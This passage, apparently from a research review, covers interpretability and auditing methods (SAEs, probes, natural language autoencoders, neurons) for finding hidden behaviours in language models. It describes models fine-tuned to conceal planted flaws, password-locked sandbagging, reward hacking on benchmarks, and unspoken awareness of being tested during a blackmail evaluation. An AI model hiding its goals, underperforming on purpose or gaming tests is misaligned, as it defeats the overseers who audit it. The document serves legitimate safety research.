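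Other tools have also been better at finding a model's individual biases than the goal behind them. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on that makes a fine-tuned model describe behaviours it has learned. Over 100 questions, the Llama version of the model reported 16 of its 52 biases with the add-on and two without it. Even with the add-on, it never reported that it was trying to please a reward model.

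### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

Results from one model may depend on how its developers trained it. AuditBench therefore covers 14 behaviours, each planted in four versions of Llama 3.3 70B, which makes 56 models. The behaviours include always flattering the user, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

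The four versions combine two ways of planting a behaviour with two ways of teaching the model to hide it. To plant a behaviour, the researchers fine-tuned the model either on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated it, or on 40,000 synthetic documents that described it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report that before any concealment training, the models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts, compared with about 9% for those trained on conversations.

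The simpler concealment training used only examples of good denials. The stronger kind, called KTO, also used confessions as examples of what not to write. It reduced confessions to about 2% and 1% in the first version of the benchmark. The researchers later found an error in the KTO data, retrained those models and repeated the experiments. The success rates below come from the corrected version.

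The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could chat with the target and usually had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right. Each tool was tested in 896 audits, 16 for each model.

The SAE tool works in four steps:

1. It runs the target on 50 fixed, general questions meant to bring out hidden behaviour.
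2. At each token, it takes the 50 latents that fire most strongly at layer 50 and looks up their labels.
3. A language model removes latents whose labels are about grammar or other low-level properties.
4. The language model scores how well the remaining latents at each token fit a common theme, and the tool drops every token that scores below 0.4.

The filters are necessary because the raw output is long. If the questions averaged 40 tokens, the second step would return 100,000 entries, including many repeats. But both filters can remove useful evidence. The third step would probably discard a latent like the one for "As" that helped produce refusals in Kazei's experiments. The fourth could drop a token where one relevant latent fired among several unrelated ones.

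The ranking is also one of the simplest available. It uses only how strongly each latent activates, so latents that are active in every conversation can fill the list. Unlike the method Cywiński and colleagues used, it doesn't give extra weight to rare latents. It also doesn't compare the target with the original Llama model or test whether a latent affects the answer. AuditBench therefore tests one basic way of choosing which latents to examine, and a poor result for its SAE tool doesn't rule out better tools.

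The most successful tools sampled text from the target in unusual ways and didn't use its activations. In text completion, the target continues a plain passage without chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message, and in prefilling, it continues a reply it didn't start. In the "scaffolded" versions, a second language model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time, and the agent gets all the results.

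| Tool added to ordinary chat | Audits that succeeded |
| --- | --- |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Results from Petri, a program that runs test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

SAEs gave little benefit on any of the four types of model. On average, the five interpretability tools that read or changed activations helped somewhat on the easiest type, which was trained on documents with the simpler concealment training. They raised the success rate there to 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models trained on conversations with the same concealment training, the rate was about 34% with or without the tools. On the models with KTO training, the tools lowered success by an average of 3.5 to 3.8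 percentage points.

The best tool, scaffolded text completion, also led because of its results on models trained on documents. It succeeded in 86.6% of audits on those with simpler concealment and 82.6% on those trained with KTO. Its average on models trained on conversations was about 31%, as implied by its overall rate of 58.0% and the equal size of the four types, which have 14 models each. On the hardest type, trained on conversations and then with KTO, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

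### Two cases with different outcomes

The SAE tool made a clear difference in one case. One model, trained on documents, expressed scepticism about AI regulation when users discussed specific laws. The agent identified this in one of 16 audits with chat alone and in eight with SAE features. The tool returned features for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, and the agent asked about AI policy until the model's bias showed.

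Taken alone, this result is unlikely to be luck. If the tool made no difference, a gap this large in its favour would arise in under 1% of comparisons between two sets of 16 audits. But the researchers picked this model out of 56 as an illustration. It was also one of the 12 models they used to set the SAE tool's coherence threshold, so the tool had a better chance here than on an unfamiliar model. Several other tools did better on the same model. Activation oracles (language models that answer questions about an activation) led to 14 successes, and scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion led to 15 each.

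In the second case, a model cheats on programming problems it can't solve. It writes code that returns the answers to the known test cases and presents this as a complete solution. The SAE tool returned a directly related feature, one for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. But the agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding and didn't check whether the model had written the test answers into its code.

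The outcomes probably differ because a feature's topic reveals more about the first model's flaw than about the second's. Asking the first model about AI regulation is enough to make it show its bias. The second model's flaw appears in programming, where a model could misbehave in many ways, such as adding security flaws or inventing function names. The agent still has to think of cheating on tests and then pose a problem that the model can't solve. Topic features therefore work best for finding flaws that appear whenever the topic comes up.

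### Why good evidence often went unused

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues call this pattern the tool-to-agent gap: a tool can surface good evidence without helping the agent succeed. They noticed it because they also tested the tools without an agent. In one test, a language model read all of a tool's output at once and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. In the other, a judge who knew the behaviour decided whether each piece of output was strong evidence for it. A tool passed this second test on a given model if the judge counted at least 10% of its output as strong evidence.

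The second test is much easier than an audit. A judge who knows that the model cheats on tests will see why a feature about programming contests matters. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues point out that agents have to sort through lists of features that might mean something without knowing what they are looking for. The counts of refusal and concealment latents have the same problem, because researchers who know the behaviour can find its latents far more easily than an auditor could.

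Agents also made poor use of good tools. In two-thirds of the audits that offered plain text completion, they never tried it. On behaviours that the scaffolded version found reliably in document-trained models, agents with the plain version succeeded in only about 15% of audits. When agents could write the start of the target's reply, they often chose words that the target would probably have written anyway.

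Other tools misled agents. Agents that read Petri's summaries asked the target about a third as many questions as agents with chat alone, and half of them used their questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself. They were better at detecting a model that defers to users who are wrong, succeeding in 41 of 64 audits instead of 17. But for a model that withholds information to protect animals, successes fell from 60 to 37. Steering towards honesty did more harm, because it often made models report faults they didn't have.

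A list of suspicious features could distract an agent in the same way. If only three of 200 shortlisted features matter, investigating the other 197 leaves the agent less time to talk to the model. A triage method's false-positive rate therefore matters as much as its ability to find relevant features, at least for agents with a fixed budget. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues expect that more capable agents may narrow the gap.

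### False alarms in a sandbagging game

Every model in AuditBench is flawed, so an agent loses nothing by making a false accusation, and it can make ten guesses. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) set the harder task of telling flawed models from sound ones. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test, for example so that a dangerous model seems safe to release.

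One team trained five models, of which three were benign and two did worse on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The team could also give models harmless oddities, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors. In 160 person-hours, the auditing team classified one of the five models correctly. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it got two right, which is still slightly worse than guessing at random.

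The auditors did not use SAEs during the game because training one for each model would have taken too long. Once everyone knew the answers, the researchers ran a public SAE on the two sandbagging models. The most active features included some for programming errors, hedging and refusal, which could suggest that a model was deliberately underperforming.

But the original Llama model would also have looked suspicious, and an auditor might have wrongly flagged it. Its most active feature on the tests had a label about an assistant explaining why it can't fulfil an unethical request, although none of the tests involved explicit refusals.

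A more specific feature, for admitting that information may be wrong, became more active on the tests in one of the sandbagging models. But it wasn't among the most active features, and its activity correlated only weakly with how much the model was sandbagging. The increase was clearest when compared with the original model and with the same model once given the password, and the auditors had neither. Taylor and colleagues were divided on whether SAEs would have helped.

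Introspection adapters gave a clearer but noisy signal on these two models. With the adapters, the models described some kind of sandbagging in 33.0% of their answers, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models that don't sandbag. The descriptions did not match what the models did.

Auditors have done better when a model isn't trained to hide its flaw. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two benign ones. The lack of concealment probably contributed to the better result, but its effect can't be isolated because each game had only five models and the flaws were very different.

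### Whether planted flaws are easier to find

Researchers planted the flaws in all these games, usually through narrow fine-tuning. Minder and colleagues showed that such training can leave traces of its subject in a model's activations, even on unrelated text. The cheating programmer may be an example, since features about programming contests appeared in response to general questions. Success rates in auditing games could therefore overstate how often auditors would find flaws that develop gradually during ordinary training.

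AuditBench gives this objection some support. Its interpretability tools helped most on models trained entirely on documents about one behaviour, and helped little on models trained on conversations, half of which were ordinary chat. Minder and colleagues' agent generally failed at that same proportion. Training on documents also teaches a model to describe its own flaw, which might explain why text completion worked so well on those models, but an unplanned flaw is unlikely to have 40,000 training documents describing it.

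Shenoy and colleagues tested this more directly. They usually train their add-on on an original model and then apply it to fine-tuned versions. For two AuditBench behaviours, they instead planted the behaviour first and then trained the add-on on that model. The model described the behaviour in 8% and 10% of its answers, compared with 22% and 26% with the usual order. A flaw already in the starting model thus seems harder to bring out, although the test covered only two behaviours and one tool.

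Planted flaws can also be harder to find than natural ones. Researchers trained many of these models to resist questioning, and a model with an accidental flaw may not resist it. Taylor and colleagues point out that a model trained directly to underperform doesn't need to reason about sandbagging, so an auditor has nothing to catch in its written reasoning. A model that started sandbagging on its own might reveal its plan there, or it might adapt to the auditors and be harder to catch.

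A natural flaw might be easier to find with an SAE than an invented one. An ordinary SAE would have no latent for a fictitious Oxford study, because the study isn't in its training text. The toxic persona latent, by contrast, was already in the SAE for GPT-4o's base model. If natural flaws mostly strengthen existing features, a generic SAE is more likely to contain those features. The failure of generic SAEs on the reward-model organism may then understate their value, but no auditing game has tested this.

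The first AuditBench models also had an unintended flaw, which the retraining has since removed. Because of the error in the KTO data, some of them continued past their own answers and wrote a reply from the user. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues discovered this by having a language model scan 11,060 audit transcripts for behaviour they hadn't planted. The invented replies appeared in 20.3% of the transcripts, almost all from models with KTO training. Reading the output was enough to find this flaw, but the models did not conceal it.

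## What feature catalogues miss and what auditors use instead

In auditing games, agents with SAE tools often did no better than agents who only talked to the model. This is partly because the rankings were crude and the agents used evidence badly, but a catalogue can also lack the latent an auditor needs. If only a small share of the latents in a catalogue are relevant to alignment, it might be because few of the model's features bear on alignment, or because the SAE never learned many of those that do. Counting latents can't distinguish between these explanations, because the count leaves out any feature the SAE didn't learn.

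### What SAEs fail to rebuild

An SAE never reconstructs a model's activations exactly. The Claude 3 Sonnet catalogues, for example, left up to 35% of the variance unexplained. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2025) studied this remainder in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, using about 247,000 activations.

The first test was whether a fixed linear formula could predict an SAE's error from the activation. If the errors were random noise, the formula would predict nothing. It explained between 15% and 72% of their variance, depending on the SAE, which suggests that SAEs mostly fail to learn some whole regions of activation space. The size of the error was even more predictable. Larger SAEs also tended to have large errors on the same tokens as smaller ones.

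For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 latents active per token, Engels and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of variance that an SAE with *M* latents leaves unexplained:

$$\text{unexplained share} \approx 0.186 + 2.708\,M^{-0.317}$$

The second term shrinks as the SAE grows, and the paper attributes it to features the SAE hasn't learned yet. The first term stays the same as the SAE grows. About 0.122 of it is nonlinear error, which the linear formula can't predict, and the rest is linear error. The values below come from the fitted curve.

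| Latents | Total unexplained | Features not yet learned | Remaining linear error | Nonlinear error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16,384 | 31.1% | 12.5% | 6.4% | 12.2% |
| 131,072 | 25.1% | 6.5% | 6.4% | 12.2% |
| 1,048,576 | 21.9% | 3.3% | 6.4% | 12.2% |
| No limit | 18.6% | 0% | 6.4% | 12.2% |

An SAE with 64 times as many latents thus leaves only about 30% less unexplained. The last row is extrapolated and could be wrong, but the data give little reason to expect that larger SAEs of the same kind would capture everything.

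When Engels and colleagues replaced activations with reconstructions, the missing part also harmed the model's predictions, with the linear and nonlinear errors each doing so roughly in proportion to their size. They then trained new SAEs on the two kinds of error. The SAE for the nonlinear error reconstructed its input less well and had less interpretable latents than the one for the linear error, so the nonlinear error may not contain many ordinary features that a larger catalogue would capture.

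We can learn little about rare behaviour from these percentages, so it is hard to say how much of what the features miss matters for alignment. But the missed part can be important. In Minder and colleagues' crosscoder, for example, it contained much of the difference between a base model and its chat version.

### Rare concepts need very large catalogues

The features an SAE hasn't learned are likely to be rare. Templeton and colleagues (2024) looked at groups of concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet, such as chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and found that the rarer a concept was, the larger a catalogue generally had to be to have a latent for it. Their rule of thumb was that a concept found once in a billion tokens needs a catalogue with about a billion live latents. They estimated that finding all the features would take much more computation than training the model did.

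By this rule, the largest Claude 3 Sonnet catalogue, with about 12 million live latents, should have separate latents only for concepts that occur at least once in about 12 million tokens of the SAE's training text. For an SAE with 65,536 latents, the limit is about once in 65,000 tokens. Text in which an AI system conceals a plan from its developers may be much rarer than either limit. A broader latent might still fire on such text, but its label would probably not mention concealment.

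A larger catalogue can therefore contain more relevant features but have a smaller relevant share. Suppose a model has 60 relevant features, ten at each of six frequencies from one in 10,000 tokens to one in a billion. By the rule, an SAE with 65,536 latents would have latents for ten of these features, and one with about a million would have them for 30. The share would fall from 0.015% to 0.003%, although the auditor would have three times as many relevant latents to find. The larger catalogue would still be missing half of the relevant features.

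The rule comes from an older SAE design and one model, so its exact numbers may not hold for newer SAEs. The underlying trade-off probably still holds, because it results from training on average error.

### Latents that miss examples of their own concept

A catalogue can have a latent for the right concept and still miss most cases of it. The latent's label is based on passages where it fires, so you can't tell from them which similar passages it misses. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) measures how often this happens.

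For each latent, GPT-4.1-mini was given 15 passages that activated the latent and asked to write ten new ones with the same properties. The latent's sensitivity is the share of new passages that activate it. GPT-4.1-mini wasn't given a label for the latent, so a bad label couldn't cause a low score.

They applied this to a Gemma 2 2B SAE with about 1 million latents. Most of the latents they tested scored well. But of 1,347 latents that were easy to interpret by the usual automated test, 82 (6%) fired on at most half of the new passages, and 23 fired on at most a fifth. To check that the new passages were fair, they had human judges rate 62 on which a latent had failed to fire. The judges found 79% of these indistinguishable from the latent's own examples, compared with 83% of passages on which the latent did fire.

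The 6% figure may be too low for the whole catalogue. Tian and colleagues excluded latents that fired too rarely to supply 15 examples and latents that often failed to fire on shortened versions of their examples. These filters removed 79% of the latents in the sample, probably including many of the rare ones that an auditor would most like to test.

Average sensitivity also fell as SAEs got wider. One known cause is feature absorption, in which a specific latent fires in place of a more general one. If an SAE has a latent for algebra, its latent for mathematics may stop firing on algebra, because activating both would increase the sparsity penalty. Similarly, a latent for harmful requests might stop firing on requests about weapons once the SAE has a latent for those. An auditor who monitored only the general latent would then miss the weapons requests, even though its label was accurate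 for every passage on which it fired.

So a larger catalogue finds rarer concepts but may cover each concept less reliably. The relevant share doesn't measure this reliability, because a latent that activates on 20% of deceptive answers counts the same as one that activates on all of them.

### Training on text from the domain of interest

If an SAE misses concepts because they are rare in its training text, researchers can train it on text about the subject they care about, where those concepts are more common. They can continue training a general SAE on that text or train a new one from scratch. They can also train a small second SAE on whatever the general one fails to reconstruct. The second SAE needs fewer latents for grammar, which the general one already covers.

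This takes much less compute than training a catalogue with a billion latents, but auditors have to choose the subject first, so they are less able to find a problem nobody thought of. They also need a lot of relevant text, which is easier to collect for biology than for models deceiving their developers. And the relevant share no longer describes the model in general, as with Weng and colleagues' 5.7%.

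The improvement can also be modest. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind suspected that the public SAEs for Gemma 2 9B recognised harmful requests poorly because they hadn't been trained on the model's own chats. Training SAEs on chats from the start and adding chats to the training of existing ones helped about equally, but adding chats closed only about half the gap between the SAE's latents and a plain probe. Even adding the harmful requests from the test's training set made no significant difference.

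### Probes compared with SAE latents

A probe avoids the catalogue, because researchers train it directly on activations from labelled examples. For a linear probe, the score is

$$s(x) = w^{\top}x + b$$

The training examples determine the direction *w* and the offset *b*. Researchers can also train the classifier on the strengths of a few SAE latents instead of the full activation.

Smith and colleagues compared the two approaches on requests with harmful intent. They expected latents to do better on unfamiliar data, because a classifier limited to a few meaningful latents should be less likely to learn accidental patterns. To test this, they held back some datasets and two jailbreaks. They also included harmless prompts that contained harmful text, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capitals.

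The researchers scored the classifiers by AUROC, the probability that a random harmful prompt gets a higher score than a random harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on its training data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar data. Single latents did much worse and couldn't fit even the training data. About 20 latents together fit the training data and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but did clearly worse on the unfamiliar data, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

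Part of the reason is reconstruction error, because the SAE discards information that matters mostly on unfamiliar data. A linear probe trained on reconstructions from all the SAE's latents scored 0.048 lower on that data than one trained on the original activations. The gap was 0.039 for the SAE that had extra training on chats. On familiar data, the gap was under 0.003.

Harmful intent may also be spread across many features. If its direction were an equal mix of 100 latents at right angles to each other, each latent would have a cosine similarity of only 0.1 with it. A probe could learn the mix directly, but a search for the best single latent would find only weak matches. The relevant fraction would then be hard to define. An auditor could count all 100 latents, because each contributes, or none, because no single one tracks harmful intent.

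The SAE did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in an early version of the training data. Only the harmless prompts contained questions, and one of the latents that best separated the two groups of prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The researchers then cleaned the data, which helped the linear probe too. They think simpler methods could also have revealed the problem, such as reading the texts that a probe scores highest.

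### Probes for reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high score on a task without doing what the developers wanted, for example by finding the answer key. Goodfire, an interpretability company, describes probes for detecting it in *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026). The company tested three large open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three common agent benchmarks and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark.

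The researchers found a direction for reward hacking by taking two groups of simple synthetic code examples and subtracting one group's average activation from the other's. To see what the direction represented, they looked for the web text that matched it most strongly. One passage described manufacturers designing processors to do well on speed tests rather than in normal use. Another described an image-conversion program that used a nearly invisible signal to hide information it would need later. Neither resembles the code examples, so the direction seems to represent something more general than a coding pattern.

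These passages also make it hard to separate topic from behaviour, since a direction that responds to writing about cheating could also respond to a model that considers cheating and decides against it. Goodfire reports that the probes caught hacks that a language model missed when it read the agents' written reasoning, and that they worked well outside their training data. This is better evidence that the probes track behaviour, but it depends on how the researchers defined a hack. Their examples, which include copying a solution from memory and reasoning about hidden tests, are not all equally serious.

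Probes also take so little compute that they can run all the time, because each score requires little more than a dot product. Goodfire mentions that an Anthropic investigation of security incidents covered 481 million transcripts, far too many for people to read. At that scale, a probe that wrongly flagged one in 1,000 innocent transcripts would produce about 481,000 false alarms, so investigators would still need a second, more careful check.

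A probe lets an auditor examine one direction instead of a million catalogue entries, but someone has to specify the behaviour first. An auditor with 50 probes learns nothing from them about a 51st kind of misconduct. Probing also doesn't give a total number of features, so it can't be used to calculate what fraction of them matter.

### Descriptions written by a natural language autoencoder

An NLA doesn't require the auditor to name a behaviour. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation. It reads the description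 and computes a new activation from it. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert x - R(z)\rVert_2^2\,\right], \qquad z \sim V(x)$$

where *V* is the verbalizer, *R* is the reconstructor and *z* is the description.

Without training, the verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received an inner activation as input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first have Claude Opus 4.5 summarise many text fragments, then train both the verbalizer and the reconstructor on pairs of summaries and activations. After this, the NLA typically captures 30% to 40% of the variance. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that let the reconstructor rebuild the activation, while the reconstructor learns to predict activations from those descriptions. This raises the figure to between 60% and 80%, so the descriptions also leave out a fair amount.

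The loss doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable, though a penalty for drifting too far from the verbalizer's starting point helps keep them readable. The researchers also checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the information seems to be mostly in the ordinary meaning of the words.

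Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language, and the descriptions led researchers to the cause. In one case where the model answered in Russian, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the prompt mentioned vodka, the first obvious cue. This made the researchers suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. It is hard to think of a probe they could have trained that would have led them to this cause.

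### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used NLAs to study whether models recognise tests without saying so. In one safety test, Claude Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer who plans to replace it is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. In one run, it declined to blackmail him, and its reasoning never mentioned a test. But an NLA description included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

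For each response, a language model checked the descriptions of 50 random tokens, and the transcript counted as aware if at least one description referred to an evaluation. More than 5% of transcripts counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model being evaluated never wrote that it suspected a test.

In the comparison group, ordinary use of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, the method flagged two of 50 transcripts (4%), both of them conversations about designing evaluations. Evaluations that barely pass the 5% threshold are weak evidence, because the threshold is only just above this background rate and small errors add up over 50 chances per transcript. If the checker wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware.

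Two other experiments make the finding more convincing. On all six evaluations tested, measured awareness rose when the model was steered towards a direction representing being tested and fell when it was steered away. Making the prompts more realistic lowered measured awareness or left it unchanged on all 11 evaluations tested, though several differences were within the noise. The measure seems to move in the right direction, but its absolute values mean little. On the blackmail test, it was lower than the rate at which the model openly said it suspected a test, apparently because the measure samples only 50 tokens from a response several thousand tokens long.

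### False claims in the descriptions

NLA descriptions often contain false statements about the text. One description of a passage about Korean history named a historical source that the passage never mentioned. Claims about a passage's general theme were more often correct than claims about names or quotations. Claims that recurred on neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. More training didn't reduce the rate of false claims.

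An auditor can check the verbalizer's claims about the text by reading the text, but has nothing comparable to check the important claims against, which are about what the model suspects or intends. Because the verbalizer is a capable language model, it could make a plausible inference that goes beyond what the activation contains. SAEs and linear probes have less capacity to do this.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore treat the descriptions as a source of hypotheses. In one example, someone had rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the correct answer was 491, and Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance and relied on it. An attribution graph supported this by showing that features for numbers ending in 91 were already active while the model read the problem. The descriptions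 referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive.

NLAs also require a lot of compute. Describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take about 5 million tokens of output, and the researchers consider anything much longer impractical. NLAs have helped in auditing games, though most agents that used them still failed.

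An NLA has no fixed list of entries, so there is no total to divide by when calculating the fraction of relevant features. An auditor can count how many descriptions mention a test, but the result is a share of the sampled tokens, not of the model's features. It also depends on the conversation and on how the auditor words the check.

### Going back to neurons

Neurons do provide a fixed denominator. Ignoring constant terms, the output of a feed-forward block is exactly the sum of its neurons' contributions:

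$$\text{feedforward}(x) = \sum_j a_j(x)\,w_j$$

Here *a<sub>j</sub>* is the strength of neuron *j* and *w<sub>j</sub>* is its fixed output direction. The sum leaves no remainder, and two teams studying the same model will have the same neurons. Researchers largely stopped using neurons because each one seemed to respond to unrelated things. Several publications from late 2026 argue that this was a mistake.

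Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, judge neurons partly by what they add to the output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs have little in common, but the neuron adds the name "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They read what a neuron adds with the J-lens, which uses gradients averaged over many token positions to identify concepts represented in a model's middle layers (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*).

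*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tests whether this is useful for safety work. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search selected neurons by their descriptions, the passages that activated them most and the concepts they added. This required no training or labelled examples. The selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with these neurons worked about as well as trained methods.

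Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, including backdoors and emergent misalignment. Like most auditing results, this one comes from models with deliberately planted flaws. They also studied models trained to "unlearn" hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and concluded that most of the methods they tested hide the knowledge instead of removing it. An auditor who relied on such a model's answers could wrongly think the knowledge was gone.

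### Whether networks were ever tangled

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay published by Goodfire, Cammarata goes further and argues that superposition was always the wrong explanation. One of the original examples of superposition was a circuit in an image model, where a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata, who helped discover the circuit in 2019, now says that nothing later in the network recovers the car feature from those neurons. Researchers had found almost no easily interpretable neurons in the same model's last layer, but in a version with ordinary design improvements and the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

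Cammarata's alternative explanation is that neurons start responding to additional, related things during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think it responded to unrelated things.

In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main function, 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. (A neuron's strength can be positive or negative, and each side is a pole.) In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons, even by its most generous measure. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), a technical companion to the essay, similarly presents neurons as sparse, predictable and possible to describe concisely.

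The 90% figure needs caution, as Cammarata acknowledges, because it depends on how many weak activations the researchers include and what they count as one job. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which could be one job or several. The essay presents its thesis as a working hypothesis, but even if the thesis is only partly right, it weakens the main reason for building a separate catalogue.

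A fixed list of neurons removes the effects of random seeds and catalogue size, but the relevant share is still hard to measure because researchers have to decide how strongly a neuron must affect a behaviour to count. *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* reports that neurons consistently crucial for handling harmful queries account for less than 1% of a model's parameters. This is in line with the small shares from SAEs, but it covers only one kind of behaviour. Most of these neurons are in the attention layers, so a count limited to feed-forward blocks would miss them. A behaviour can also involve hundreds of readable neurons, as Arora and colleagues found even for a question about a state capital.

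### Why two laboratories changed their priorities

Both Google DeepMind and Anthropic have moved away from trying to explain whole models. The comparison with probes was part of Google DeepMind's reason. Smith and colleagues wrote in 2025 that this comparison wouldn't have been enough by itself, but other researchers had also reported disappointing results from SAEs for steering and for removing dangerous knowledge. Most of the clear successes involved narrow or artificial tasks. Smith and colleagues argued that if SAEs were a major advance, it should be easier to find cases where they beat simple methods. The team made basic research on SAEs a lower priority but kept SAEs as a tool, especially for exploring failures that nobody understands.

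In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues extended this to the team's whole agenda in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to problems that directly affect whether advanced AI goes well, choosing the ones they are best suited to and measuring progress by experiment. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on the same change, Nanda emphasises tasks that researchers can test on today's models.

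Anthropic announced a similar change on December 3, 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, particularly detecting misalignment that models don't express and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

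Lindsey's reasons concern the models more than the failings of SAEs. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only a model's output may miss more. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Anthropic has also had to investigate real incidents, including attacks by its models on outside computer systems, and these investigations often depend on what the model represented internally when it acted. Investigators need to explain a particular transcript, so they have little use for an inventory of everything the model knows.

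### The case for complete catalogues

The strongest argument for still trying to build complete catalogues is that they could reveal problems nobody expects. *i am the golden gate bridge*, a commentary on the Claude 3 Sonnet results, stresses that researchers need to train a catalogue only once per model and can then search it with little extra work for anything, including things they hadn't thought to look for. A probe can't do this because someone has to choose its training examples.

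A related problem is that models may not use human concepts. Sharkey and colleagues consider reverse engineering necessary because AI systems and people represent things differently and perform different tasks. If a model's misconduct depended on a concept people have no word for, nobody would think to train a probe for it, and an NLA might have difficulty describing it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that some information may be impossible to put into words. For instance, a model with a backdoor might be unable to describe the trigger even though other methods could detect it.

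A complete and accurately labelled catalogue would also let an auditor treat the absence of a latent for some kind of deception as real evidence about the model. At present, the SAE could simply have missed it.

These arguments support the goal more than they support SAEs. NLAs and neurons can also reveal things nobody asked about, as the Russian answers showed, and no current SAE is close to complete. Smith and colleagues think some of the flaws may be fixable, since Matryoshka SAEs substantially reduced feature absorption with a fairly small change to the training objective. Engels and colleagues' fitted curve is less encouraging, because it implies that adding latents alone would never explain the last 18.6% of the variance in the Gemma activations. If Cammarata is right, researchers may not need to solve that problem, because the network's own neurons would already be the parts list.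 Researchers would still have to describe the neurons and trace how they act together.
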